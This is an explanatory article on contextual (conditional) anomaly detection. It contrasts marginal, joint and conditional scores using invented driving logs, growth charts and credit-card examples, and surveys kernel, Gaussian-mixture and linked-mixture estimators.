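# Contextual and conditional anomalies: detecting a feature value that is unusual given the others

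## What is a contextual anomaly?

A contextual anomaly, or conditional anomaly, is a value that looks ordinary by itself but is unusual under the conditions in which it occurs. For example, a speed of 60 km/h is ordinary for a car on a dry road but unusual, and possibly dangerous, on ice. Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that searches data for cases unlike the rest. Most of its methods compare each case with all the others, so they can easily miss the car on ice. A contextual method compares that car with other cars on ice.

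An analyst divides the features of each case into two groups. Context features, written x, determine what is normal but do not themselves count as signs of trouble, such as the condition of the road. Behaviour features, written y, are the features under examination, such as speed. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A cardiologist checking whether a patient's aorta is too wide has to allow for the patient's age, sex, height and weight, because the normal width depends on all of them. She is not looking here for patients who are overweight or short for their age, so height and weight go into x, and the diameter of the aorta goes into y.

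Either group can hold several features. *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* covers the case where y is a single variable and x is everything else. *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data* (Hong and Hauskrecht, 2016) allows y to include several responses.

### Three distributions in a driving log

Suppose a log from a fleet of cars has 10,000 records, each giving the road condition and the car's speed at one moment of driving. The numbers here are invented.

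| Road | Under 40 km/h | 40–54 km/h | 55–64 km/h | 65 km/h or more | All speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 200 | 2,600 | 3,450 | 2,750 | 9,000 |
| Icy | 985 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 995 |
| Flooded | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All roads | 1,190 | 2,605 | 3,455 | 2,750 | 10,000 |

The average speed is about 60 km/h on dry roads, with a standard deviation of 10, and about 25 km/h on ice, with a standard deviation of 6. The five records from flooded roads average 15 km/h.

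The marginal distribution, p(y), describes speed regardless of the road. It is calculated from the bottom row of the table, where 3,455 of the 10,000 records lie between 55 and 64 km/h. That band has a marginal probability of about 0.35, the highest of any band, so 60 km/h is a normal speed when the road is ignored.

The joint distribution, p(x, y), describes road and speed together. Five records in 10,000 combine ice with a speed between 55 and 64 km/h, which gives a joint probability of 0.0005.

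The conditional distribution, p(y | x), describes speed within one kind of road; the vertical bar means "given". Its definition is

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the share of records with that road condition. For the 55–64 band on ice this is 0.0005 / 0.0995, or about 0.005: one icy record in 200. On dry roads the same band has a conditional probability of 3,450 / 9,000, or 0.38. The speed has not changed between the two calculations, only the group of records against which the analyst compares it.

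The arithmetic also explains why the marginal distribution conceals the dangerous cars. A marginal probability is an average of the conditional ones, with each context weighted by how common it is:

p(y) = Σ p(x) p(y | x), summed over all contexts x.

Dry roads make up 90% of the log, so they dominate the sum. Of the 3,455 records in the 55–64 band, 3,450 come from dry roads, so a seemingly general fact about speed is almost entirely a fact about speed on dry roads. *Out of Context* (2026) describes the same mechanism in systems that combine several kinds of input, such as images and other sensor data. When a detector pools the distributions of different contexts into one reference, variation between contexts mixes with abnormal behaviour and hides it. The paper's example is an image of a person in a museum gallery. Whether the image shows anything abnormal depends on the circumstances, such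 as the hour of the night.

Adding the road condition to the data is not enough by itself. Hong and Hauskrecht object that most existing methods look for unusual patterns in the joint space of all features, which means they treat road condition and speed alike. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) makes a similar criticism of subspace methods, which search for small sets of features in which a case stands out but typically treat all features equally. Such detectors measure how rare the combination of ice and 60 km/h is, whereas the driver wants to know how rare 60 km/h is among cars already on ice.

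Bindini and colleagues therefore define the task by the conditional distribution alone. Given a set of pairs (x, y), the analyst fits a model of p(y | x) and assigns each case a score that rises as its conditional probability falls. Someone still has to choose the score above which a case deserves attention. When speed is continuous, p(y | x) is a density (probability per km/h) rather than a probability. The table avoids this complication by grouping speeds into bands.

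### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a broad survey of the field, sorts anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single case that stands out from the rest of the data, such as a card payment far above the cardholder's usual spending or a speed of 190 km/h in the driving log.

The survey illustrates a contextual anomaly with a shopper who spends about $100 a week, except in Christmas week, when they spend $1,000. Spending $1,000 in a week of July would be anomalous even though the same amount is normal at Christmas, so a threshold on the amount alone cannot separate the two weeks.

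A collective anomaly is a group of related cases that is unusual as a group, even if no member is unusual alone. The survey's example is an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A low reading is a normal part of the trace, but the same low reading that lasts abnormally long corresponds to a premature contraction of the heart. A computer attack can also be a collective anomaly. A buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer may each be unremarkable in a log of events, but the three in succession match a typical intrusion followed by the copying of data.

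In a car, the equivalent might be a speedometer that shows exactly 60 km/h for an hour of stop-and-go traffic on dry roads. Each reading is normal for a dry road, so a test that checks records one at a time, with road condition as the only context, would pass them all. An analyst could catch the fault by adding the previous few minutes of readings to x. This fits the survey's remark that one can turn a point or collective problem into a contextual one by adding information about context.

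The boundaries between the types are therefore less firm than the names suggest, and the definitions also differ slightly. Chandola and colleagues call a case a contextual anomaly if it is anomalous in a specific context, "but not otherwise". That excludes 190 km/h on ice, because 190 km/h is strange on any road in the log. The definition by p(y | x) includes it, since the speed is extremely improbable given ice. The probabilistic definition seems better for practical purposes, because a detector should still flag an improbable speed on ice even if that speed would be improbable on dry roads too.

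Contextual methods require someone to specify the context. The survey describes this requirement as their main disadvantage, and choosing the context features is a difficult judgement.

### Time and place as context

According to Chandola and colleagues, researchers had studied contextual anomalies mostly in time series and spatial data. In a time series, x is the time and y is the quantity measured. Their example is a temperature of 35°F (about 2°C), which might be normal for a place in winter but would be an anomaly there in summer. In a rainfall map, x is the longitude and latitude and y is the amount of rain, and an amount typical of a rainforest would be anomalous in a desert.

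Time and place are context features, like the condition of a road, so the definition by p(y | x) covers them unchanged. They are harder to handle in practice, because many records can come from icy roads, but a particular instant occurs only once and two weather stations rarely have the same coordinates. Since the analyst can't simply count matching records, they have to pool similar times, such as all the Januaries on record, or compare a place with its neighbours.

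The survey lists two further sources of context. In a network, a node's connections define its neighbourhood. Where the data have no such structure, analysts can group cases by profile, as banks do to detect card fraud. A bank may use the customer as the context and compare a payment with that customer's past payments, or use the location and compare it with other payments made in the same area. The two comparisons can give different results, since a large payment in an expensive shopping district may be normal for the district but very unusual for the customer.

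### Growth charts and unwanted alarms

Age is also a kind of time, and people judged measurements against it long before computer scientists did. *Design and other methodological considerations*, an article on growth charts for fetuses and newborns, describes the most famous early record of human growth. Between 1759 and 1777, Count Philibert Gueneau de Montbeillard measured his son's height nearly every six months, from birth to the age of 18. Measurements of one boy can't show how height is distributed at each age. According to *Current Issues in the Development of Foetal Growth References and Standards*, Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) first applied the normal distribution to body measurements, and Francis Galton (1822–1911) introduced percentile scores, using data on height from birth to adulthood. Height at a given age follows a normal distribution, which is a statement about p(y | x),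 where x is age and y is height.

A growth chart draws a few centiles of this conditional distribution as curves. The 3rd centile at age five, for instance, is the height that 3 in 100 five-year-olds fall below. *NCHS Growth Curves for Children* (Hamill, 1977) presents United States charts of weight, length or stature, and head circumference at each age from birth to 18. It also includes curves of body weight for length. Length is a behaviour feature in one chart and a context feature in another, so the division into x and y depends on the question rather than on the measurement itself.

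Taking the parents' heights into account can change how unusual a child's height is for their age. *Standards for Children's Height at Ages 2-9 Years* (Tanner, Goldstein and Whitehouse, 1970) presents British charts that allow for the average height of the two parents. If a child is at the 3rd centile for age on the existing charts and the parents average the 3rd centile for adults, the child moves up to the 20th centile on the new charts, which is unremarkable. If the parents average the 97th centile, the child drops to about the 1st. A doctor who ignored the parents' heights would worry too much about the first child and too little about the second.

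The same reasoning applies to laboratory results in medicine. A reference interval is the range that contains most results from a comparable group of healthy people. According to the article on fetal and newborn charts, the same concepts apply to blood levels of substances such as albumin and ferritin during pregnancy. Bindini and colleagues trace the statistical work on intervals and centile curves to papers by Goldstein in 1972 and Healy in 1978, though the underlying idea appears much earlier in the history of growth charts.

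Growth charts also show that "normal" can mean either typical or healthy. *Extending World Health Organization weight-for-age reference curves to older children* explains that the organisation publishes "standard" curves for children up to five, which should reflect growth under optimal conditions, and "reference" curves for ages 5 to 19, which describe how children currently grow and are based on American data from 1963 to 1975. A child in the middle of a reference curve is typical of the children in those data but not necessarily healthy. The driving log is a reference in this sense. If most of its drivers had taken icy roads at 60 km/h, that speed would have been normal on ice even though it would have been just as dangerous.

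Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) introduced the general problem to data mining in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*. They argued that finding the hardest-to-detect anomalies matters less than reporting interesting ones, because people soon stop using software that sends them too many unremarkable cases. Data often include features that the user would never regard as a direct sign of an anomaly, which Song and colleagues call environmental attributes. An analyst cannot simply delete these, because they affect what to expect of the remaining features, called indicator attributes. Song and colleagues therefore used a general-purpose statistical model to learn how the indicator attributes depend on the environmental ones, and looked for cases that break this dependence. In the driving log, an alarm should be about a car's speed, and an icy road alone should not set one off.

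Growth charts and conditional anomaly detection thus share a definition, though medical statisticians speak of covariates and responses, while Song and colleagues speak of environmental and indicator attributes. Yet Bindini and colleagues observe that the medical literature "does not intersect" with the more recent machine learning one. They make the remark in passing and offer no citation counts, so it is best taken as the impression of researchers who work in both fields. On the machine learning side, *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* takes its main motivation from clinical and biomedical data, so a lack of interest in medicine cannot explain the separation.

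### When an agent chooses the speed

The driver in the log could also be a machine. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring a high total of a numerical reward. At each step it receives a state, a description of the current situation, which for a car might consist of the road condition x and the speed y. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, such as braking or accelerating. The designed reward is the reward function the designer wrote, such as one point per kilometre covered and a large penalty for a crash. The intended reward is the function that would express what the designer wants. The two can differ without anyone noticing, particularly in states the designer never thought about. For example, a reward written with only dry and icy roads in mind may guide the agent badly in a flood.

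## How does it differ from a rare state?

Any car on a flooded road is in a rare state because the log contains few floods, but the driver may still have chosen the speed that careful people choose in a flood. A detector that searches for rare combinations of road condition x and speed y will probably flag this car anyway, because p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) and p(x) is small. A detector that uses only p(y | x) will not, because p(x) does not affect its score.

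The definition of p(y | x) rearranges to p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the signs gives

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

Each of the three terms measures rarity, since −log p grows as p shrinks. The left side is the joint rarity of the whole state, which a joint detector uses as its score. The first term on the right is the rarity of the context, which depends only on the road, and the second is the rarity of the behaviour within that context. A joint score of 10 could be 4 + 6 or 8 + 2, so an analyst can't tell from the total alone whether the road or the speed raised it.

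### A faster driving log

The speed bands in the first driving log are too wide to show how closely the two terms can offset each other. The rest of the example therefore uses a second invented log of 10,000 records, from a fleet that drives mostly on open highways. In this log, speed follows a normal distribution on each kind of road.

| Road | Share of records | Records | Mean speed | Standard deviation |
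|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 97.95% | 9,795 | 90 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Icy | 2% | 200 | 40 km/h | 8 km/h |
| Flooded | 0.05% | 5 | 25 km/h | 5 km/h |

Five records are too few to establish an average, let alone a spread, but suppose for now that the figures for floods are right.

Compare a car doing 60 km/h on ice with a car doing 25 km/h on a flooded road. The car on ice is 20 km/h above the icy average, or 2.5 standard deviations, and only about one icy record in 160 is that fast or faster. The car in the flood is exactly at the flooded average. The height of the normal curve at each speed gives the conditional density, and multiplying by the road's share of the log gives the joint density:

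60 km/h on ice: 0.02 × 0.00219 = 0.000044 per km/h

25 km/h on a flooded road: 0.0005 × 0.0798 = 0.000040 per km/h

By this measure, the sensible driver in the flood is slightly rarer than the fast driver on ice. Taking natural logarithms shows where each score comes from.

| Car | Deviations from the road's mean | Rarity of the road | Rarity of the speed on that road | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
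| 90 km/h, dry | 0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 60 km/h, icy | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 25 km/h, flooded | 0 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| 85 km/h, icy | 5.6 | 3.9 | 18.8 | 22.7 |

Suppose the fleet manager sets the joint density threshold so that it just catches a car doing 60 km/h on ice. It also catches the car doing 25 km/h in the flood, along with every other car on a flooded road, because the flooded density peaks at 25 km/h and is below the threshold even there. On dry roads, the same threshold catches only cars slower than about 36 km/h or faster than about 144 km/h. One joint threshold therefore sets a different standard for each road condition, catching speeds more than 3.6 standard deviations from the mean on dry roads, more than 2.5 on ice, and any speed in a flood. These standards follow from how often each condition appears in the log and how widely speeds vary in it, not from anyone's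 choice.

The joint test does take the road into account, though. At 85 km/h on ice, the joint density drops to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and both tests easily flag the car. A car in a flood would have to reach 50 km/h, twice the normal speed there, to get the same joint score. The joint test ranks cars wrongly when one has a moderately unusual speed on a fairly rare road and another has a normal speed on a very rare one.

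The conditional test produces many more alarms than the joint threshold. A rule that flags every speed at least 2.5 standard deviations from the mean for its road will flag 1.2% of records even if nothing is wrong. In this log, that is about 124 alarms, nearly all on dry roads, compared with about 11 from the joint threshold. If the manager had time to look at only 11 cars, the conditional cut-off would have to rise to about 3.3 standard deviations, and 60 km/h on ice would no longer be flagged. One remedy is to allow a separate threshold for each context, as *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* does. The manager could then be stricter on ice, where speeding is more dangerous. How strict to be depends on the harm that could result from missing a dangerous car, which can't be calculated from any measure of rarity.

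*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the difference more generally. It treats anomaly detection as estimating a density level set, the region where the density of normal data stays above some threshold. For contextual anomalies, it replaces the distribution of normal data with a conditional one. A joint detector draws a single boundary around all the normal combinations of road and speed, while a conditional detector draws a separate boundary for each road around its normal speeds.

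### Checking speed alone

A check on speed alone does worse than either test. Across the whole log, the average speed is 89 km/h and the standard deviation is 16.5 km/h. A speed of 60 km/h is less than 1.8 standard deviations below average, so a cut-off of 2.5 misses the car on ice. It also misses a car doing 85 km/h on ice, because that speed is close to the average. The check does flag speeds below about 48 km/h, which include about 166 of the 200 records from icy roads, most of them from people driving at a normal speed for ice.

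*Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* explains this loss of precision with the law of total variance. The law splits variance, the square of the standard deviation, into the average variance within contexts and the variance between the averages of different contexts. In the driving log, the total variance is about 273, of which 222 lies within roads and 51 between them. On ice alone the variance is only 64, so a given departure from normal stands out much more there.

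The paper presents this as an advantage over joint models, but the formula describes p(y), the distribution of speed across all roads. A joint density that includes the road already accounts for the narrower spread of speeds on ice. The variance argument is therefore an objection to checking speed alone. The objection to the joint test is its extra term, −log p(x).

### Four combinations

A context can be common or rare, and the behaviour within it can be normal or abnormal. The next table shows the results of the three tests on one example of each combination. The speed check and the conditional test both use a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations, and the joint threshold is set to just catch 60 km/h on ice.

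| Car | Context | Behaviour | Speed alone | Joint | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h, dry | Common | Normal | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 140 km/h, dry | Common | Abnormal | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| 25 km/h, flooded | Rare | Normal | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| 45 km/h, flooded | Rare | Abnormal | Flags | Flags | Flags |

The joint test misses a very fast car on a dry road because dry roads are common, and it wrongly flags a car at a sensible speed on a flooded road because floods are rare. It correctly scores the faster of the two cars on flooded roads higher, at 18.1 against 10.1, but both end up on the manager's list. The check on speed alone flags the faster of these two for the wrong reason, since 45 km/h is unusually slow for the log as a whole.

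*MCODE* (Hong and Hauskrecht, 2015) gives two medical examples of such mistakes. A patient's diagnosis may fit the symptoms perfectly, yet an unconditional detector flags the case because the disease is rare. A moderately high dose of a drug may be common among patients of all ages but abnormal for a child, and a detector that ignores age will miss it. The paper describes both as failures of unconditional detection, which looks for low values of p(x, y) or p(y). The false alarm can come from the joint distribution, but the missed dose is a failure of the marginal distribution, because a joint model that included age could still recognise the dose as unusual.

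Hong and Hauskrecht's later paper defines these anomalies more precisely, as responses so different from others in similar contexts that we suspect a different mechanism produced them. By this definition, the car doing 25 km/h in the flood is clearly not an anomaly, because its driver responded to the road as other drivers do and only the road was unusual.

Liang and Parthasarathy's *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (2016) illustrates the same problem with credit cards, using the cardholder's income as context and transaction size as behaviour. Two invented cardholders have extreme incomes, one low and one high, and spend about as much as their incomes would suggest. Three others make transactions that are ordinary in size but don't fit their incomes. A detector that uses only transaction size misses those three. One that pools income with spending flags all five, along with two more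 cardholders whose spending differs from that of people with similar incomes.

When Liang and Parthasarathy ran the earlier method of Song and colleagues on this example, it ranked the cardholder labelled B highest, although B is one of the two whose spending fits their income. It ranked the three whose spending does not fit their income far below everyone else. The method is called conditional, but the rarity of the context evidently still affects its scores. Bindini and colleagues make the same criticism, saying that the method may exaggerate how abnormal a case is when the context is unusual, just as a joint model would.

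A figure in *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection* shows the same disagreement with people's height and weight. One object lies far from all the others, so methods based on distance or density treat it as abnormal. A method that models how weight depends on height treats it as normal, because its weight is about right for its height.

Bindini and colleagues also tested this on girls' heights simulated from the World Health Organization's growth curves, with far more young girls than older ones in the training data. They used an isolation forest, a standard detector that flags cases that a few random splits can separate from the rest. It flagged girls at ages that were rare in the data but missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age. This single simulation used a deliberately uneven spread of ages, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

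*Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* compares joint and conditional models more directly. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress each record and then try to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction is a sign of an anomaly. The two versions share one architecture, but the joint model treats all the features alike, while the conditional model reconstructs the behaviour features with the help of a context feature. The paper measures performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

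Averaged over eight datasets, the conditional version scored 0.797 and the joint version 0.760. The conditional version did better on four datasets, worse on two and the same on two. By far the largest gain, from 0.678 to 0.895, came from a dataset of 1,066 solar flare records with only 43 anomalies. Without that dataset, the average gain falls from 0.037 to about 0.012. The paper calls the improvement consistent, which seems too strong.

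There is also a theoretical case for modelling only the conditional distribution. Bindini and colleagues say that a conditional model uses data more efficiently and so suits fields where data are scarce. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* cites the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem than the task requires. For example, a detector looking for odd behaviour among thousands of user accounts does not need to learn how common each account is. However, the efficiency gain is not guaranteed for small datasets. The same paper cites Ng and Jordan's comparison of two classifiers, in which the model of the joint distribution could do better when data were very scarce because its stronger assumptions kept its estimates stable.

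### Reversing the question

It is easy to confuse p(speed | ice) with p(ice | speed). The first asks how unusual a speed is among cars on ice. The second asks how likely a car is to be on ice, given its speed. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

In the log, about 91% of the cars doing 40 km/h are on ice, compared with about 1.2% of those doing 60 km/h. These figures would help someone guess the road condition from the speed, or check a road sensor that might be faulty. They do not measure how badly someone is driving, because they depend on how common ice is. If the fleet spent twice as much time on ice, p(ice | 60 km/h) would roughly double, while p(60 km/h | ice) would stay the same.

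Another approach divides the joint probability by both marginal ones. The resulting ratio can be written in three equivalent ways:

p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) = p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x | y) / p(x).

The ratio equals 1 if road and speed are independent, and it falls below 1 if they occur together less often than independence would predict. Data miners call this ratio "lift" and usually look for high values, whereas an anomaly detector looks for low ones.

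Das (2009), in *Detecting Patterns of Anomalies*, arrives at this ratio using records of shipping containers entering the United States. The data contain more than 4,000 shippers, and over 20% of records name a shipper who appears only once in the training data. A joint model makes all of those records look odd, even though a new shipper is often of no interest. Das first divides the joint probability of shipper and country by the probability of the country. This gives a conditional probability, so a rare country no longer makes a record look odd. Das then divides by the probability of the shipper for the same reason.

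The result is symmetric in the two features, so we don't need to choose one as the context. Applying it to the driving log produces some surprising results.

| Car | Deviations from the road's mean | p(road given speed) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, icy | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.61 |
| 85 km/h, icy | 5.6 | Almost 0 | 0.0000003 |
| 25 km/h, flooded | 0 | 19% | 373 |
| 140 km/h, dry | 3.3 | Almost 100% | 1.02 |

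The ratio correctly treats the flooded car as normal, since 25 km/h is hundreds of times more common in a flood than in the log as a whole. It also flags 85 km/h on ice. But it misses 60 km/h on ice, which scores 0.61, far above the cut-offs of 0.001 to 0.02 that Das tried. That speed is fairly uncommon on dry roads too, so p(y) is small. The ratio also misses 140 km/h on a dry road, because that speed is no rarer on dry roads than in the log overall. Das acknowledges that the method does not detect values that are merely rare.

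The method also ignores contexts with few examples. Das adds one to each count to avoid probabilities of zero, so a value must appear at least 50 times before any ratio involving it can fall below 0.02. With five flooded records in the log, no speed in a flood could set off an alarm, which prevents false alarms about careful drivers but also means reckless ones are missed.

### Should anomaly detection be conditional by default?

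In *Out of Context*, Kevin Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue that abnormality is a relation between an observation and the conditions in which it occurs, rather than a property of the observation itself. A raised heart rate is normal during exercise but may indicate an emergency at rest. A monitor should therefore treat the heart rate as the signal it is checking and use an accelerometer, which measures movement, as evidence about the context. Most systems that combine several sensors give all of them the same role and produce a single joint score.

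The paper's formal argument relies on p(y) being an average over contexts, which can hide an abnormal value. A better estimate of p(y) doesn't help, because many different sets of conditional distributions have the same average. For example, two fleets could have the same overall distribution of speeds but drive at very different speeds on ice.

A detector also can't avoid the problem by comparing each case with every context and keeping the best or worst match. If it keeps the best match, it compares a car doing 60 km/h on ice with cars on a dry road, where that speed is only slow, and doesn't flag it. If it keeps the worst match, it flags a car doing an ordinary 90 km/h on a dry road, because that speed is 13 standard deviations too fast for a flood.

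Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue that a model trained on all the sensors together can't be relied on to pick up the context by itself, as some researchers think it will. Such models learn to predict or reconstruct their inputs, and nothing in that training separates the conditions from the behaviour. They make a similar argument against relying on a large enough generative model to learn the context from the data. Greater capacity leaves the objective unconditional, so the model could describe the data accurately and still confuse a change of context with an anomaly.

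This second reply is only partly convincing. If a model has learned p(x, y) accurately, an analyst can recover p(y | x) by dividing by p(x). The mistake is to use p(x, y) or p(y) as the score, a choice made after the learning. Wilkinghoff and colleagues seem to accept something close to this when they describe the problem as one of calibration rather than a failure of marginal modelling.

The remaining objection is that conditional models are harder to use in practice because they are more complex and may need data from every operating condition. Wilkinghoff and colleagues reply that people who ignore context have to adjust thresholds by hand or retrain the system after conditions change. They add that any detector will flag a new context as an anomaly if its training data lacked variety. This is reasonable, but they report no experiments and don't estimate how much work either approach takes.

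They mainly criticize models that ignore context, rather than models that include it in a joint distribution. But they also say that joint representations have the same effect, because these merge the contexts into one shared description. That may be true of some neural networks, but it does not follow from the mathematics. In the driving log, the joint density of 60 km/h is 80 times lower on ice than on a dry road, so the joint model still distinguishes the two roads. The narrower problem is that it adds the rarity of the road to the score.

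Wilkinghoff and colleagues also concede that some anomalies do not depend on context. A reading of 400 km/h from an ordinary car indicates a fault on any road. They think a marginal model may be preferable in such cases because it is simpler. They note that existing classifications do not establish when each kind of test is enough, and they call for a theory that does.

They also accept that a context can itself be an anomaly. This matters in one of Das's experiments, where Das replaced 1,000 of 10,000 container records from June 2002 with records from June 2003 and compared the ratio with a second method that scores how rare each value or small combination of values is. The rarity method was best at finding the inserted records, apparently because many contained combinations that had not occurred in the training data. But on records of network connections, it flagged so many normal cases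 that Das left it out of the plots.

If the log records the road condition, a fleet manager who wants to detect floods as well as speeding can report −log p(x) and −log p(y | x) as separate scores. For the car doing 25 km/h in the flood, these would show a very rare road condition and a normal speed, whereas the joint score would be almost identical to that of the car doing 60 km/h on ice. The designer of a reward written for dry and icy roads would also have good reason to watch −log p(x).

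## How do conditional-density methods work?

In the second driving log, the normal distribution of speeds on each road was given. A fleet manager with real data has only the records and must estimate p(y | x) from them. This is easy for dry roads, which have thousands of records. In rarer contexts, the estimator must also use records from other contexts, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

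### Counts and kernels

The simplest estimator divides one count by another, as in the calculation for ice in the first log. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs separate data for each context.

The second log has 200 icy records. Suppose the manager adds four yes/no features to the context, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining, whether the road is steep and whether the car is loaded. The icy records now split into 16 contexts, with an average of 12.5 records each. In a context with 12 records, the estimated share of any speed band is either zero or at least 1 in 12, so the counts can't measure a share as small as 1 in 160. Each further yes/no feature halves the average.

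Counting also fails when the context is a continuous quantity such as the temperature of the road surface, just as it does for time and place. A kernel estimator gives every record a weight that falls as its context becomes less similar to the one in question. The kernel K is the function that sets these weights, usually a bell curve, and its width is the bandwidth. The conditional estimate is a ratio of two kernel estimates, one of the joint density and one of the context density:

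p̂(y | x) = Σ Kₕ(x − xᵢ) K_b(y − yᵢ) / Σ Kₕ(x − xᵢ), summed over all records i,

where h is the bandwidth for the context and b the bandwidth for the behaviour. With a bandwidth of 1°C, a record from a road 1°C warmer counts 61% as much as one from a road at exactly the right temperature, and a record 3°C away counts about 1%.

Jiang and Pei, in *Outlier Detection on Uncertain Data*, apply kernels to cases such as product reviews and temperature sensors. For a sensor, the context is its location and the behaviour is its readings. They multiply the density of a reading among the sensor's own readings by the density of the sensor's location among sensors that give similar readings, then divide by the density of that location among all sensors. In one of their examples, a product receives few reviews with the top grade of 5, so a 5 looks odd when the analyst considers that product alone. But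 two similar products receive many 5s and hardly any 1s, which suggests that the first product's lowest grades are the ones to examine.

Jiang and Pei set the bandwidth with a common rule, 1.06σn^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation and n the number of records. In the second driving log, this gives a bandwidth for speed of about 2.5 km/h on dry roads and 2.9 km/h on ice. In the flood it gives 3.8 km/h, not much less than the standard deviation of 5 km/h, so the density estimated from those five records shows little detail. Jiang and Pei therefore use the density of the context as a measure of confidence in the result. The exact calculation is slow because it compares every reading with every other, so they ignore readings beyond a chosen distance.

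Kernel methods can handle more context features before data run short, but the shortage still comes. Suppose the context features are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, and a record counts as similar if it lies within a window covering a tenth of each range. Of 10,000 records, about 1,000 are similar with one context feature, 100 with two, and one with four. A wider window would include more records, but it would mix different contexts, such as roads at 1°C and −5°C.

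### The conditional of a Gaussian mixture

A Gaussian mixture describes data as a weighted sum of normal distributions, called components. *On the Connection of Generative Models and Discriminative Models for Anomaly Detection* (2022) recommends it for data whose distribution is complex and unknown. If the data form a few clusters, a mixture needs less data than a kernel estimator because it summarises all the records in a few means, spreads and weights.

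Given a mixture for the joint distribution of one context feature and one behaviour feature, the conditional distribution is another mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ wⱼ(x) N(y; mⱼ(x), sⱼ²), summed over components j,

where N(y; m, s²) is the normal density at y with mean m and variance s². Let component j have overall weight wⱼ, context mean μⱼ and variance τⱼ², behaviour mean νⱼ and variance vⱼ, and covariance cⱼ between the two. Then

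wⱼ(x) = wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, τⱼ²) / Σ wₖ N(x; μₖ, τₖ²), summed over components k,

mⱼ(x) = νⱼ + (cⱼ / τⱼ²)(x − μⱼ), and sⱼ² = vⱼ − cⱼ² / τⱼ².

The weight wⱼ(x) is the probability that component j produced a case with context x. Within each component, the expected behaviour changes linearly with the context.

Suppose the cars record the road's grip instead of its name. Ignoring floods, the readings average 0.8 on dry roads and 0.2 on ice, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both. Within each component, grip and speed are unrelated, so only the weights change with x.

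| Grip reading | Weight of the icy component | Density of 85 km/h given this grip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 89% | 0.0027 |
| 0.3 | 99.97% | 0.000008 |

A reading of 0.5 is equally far from both averages, so it provides no evidence either way, and the icy weight equals ice's share of the log. If the reading is slightly lower, the road is almost certainly icy and 85 km/h is a very improbable speed.

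Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) is exact here because the marginal densities of a Gaussian mixture have simple formulas, as *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) notes. The paper warns that the usual fitting procedure sometimes converges to a poor solution. It therefore fits many mixtures to random resamples of the data and averages those it keeps.

*Sparse Gaussian Markov Random Field Mixtures for Anomaly Detection* monitors a compressor in oil production by predicting each sensor's reading from all the others. It uses "gating functions" to set the model's weights for each data point. A compressor has several normal modes of operation, and the paper reports far fewer false alerts when the model can distinguish them.

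A weakness of the joint mixture is that it is fitted to the contexts as well as the behaviour. If the log has twenty context features and one speed, most of the components may describe common combinations of weather and traffic and capture little about how fast people drive in them.

### Song and colleagues' linked mixtures

The method in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* uses one mixture for the context features and another for the behaviour features, and connects them with a table of probabilities. *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* describes the model as a process that could have generated the data. The process draws a case's context x from one of the context components, Uᵢ. It then chooses a behaviour component Vⱼ with probability p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) and draws the behaviour y from Vⱼ.

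The analyst observes x but not the component that produced it, so the conditional density averages over the possibilities:

p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(Uᵢ | x) Σⱼ p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) p(y | Vⱼ).

For the driving log, the context components might be dry and icy roads, and the behaviour components might be fast driving (mean 90 km/h, standard deviation 15 km/h) and slow driving (mean 40 km/h, standard deviation 8 km/h). If everyone slows down on ice, the table pairs each road condition with one behaviour component. The table is less simple if 2% of drivers on ice drive as they would on a dry road.

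| Context component | Fast driving | Slow driving |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100% | 0% |
| Icy | 2% | 98% |

The analyst has to estimate the components and the table together, without knowing which component produced which record. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a rough guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates how likely each pair of components is to have produced each record. On a road that is certainly icy, for example, a car doing 65 km/h might have a 0.74 probability of belonging to the slow-driving component and 0.26 of belonging to the fast-driving one. The maximisation step then recalculates every mean, spread and table entry, counting that car as 0.74 of a slow-driving record and 0.26 of a fast-driving one. Neither step can lower the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model, and the procedure stops when the likelihood barely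 rises.

Song and colleagues propose three versions. DIRECT optimises all the parameters at once. FULL fits the normal components first and then the table. SPLIT fits the context components, the behaviour components and the table separately. Separate fitting makes each problem smaller, but the behaviour components are then fitted without regard to context, so a cluster of speeds that is obvious on ice could disappear among the dry-road speeds.

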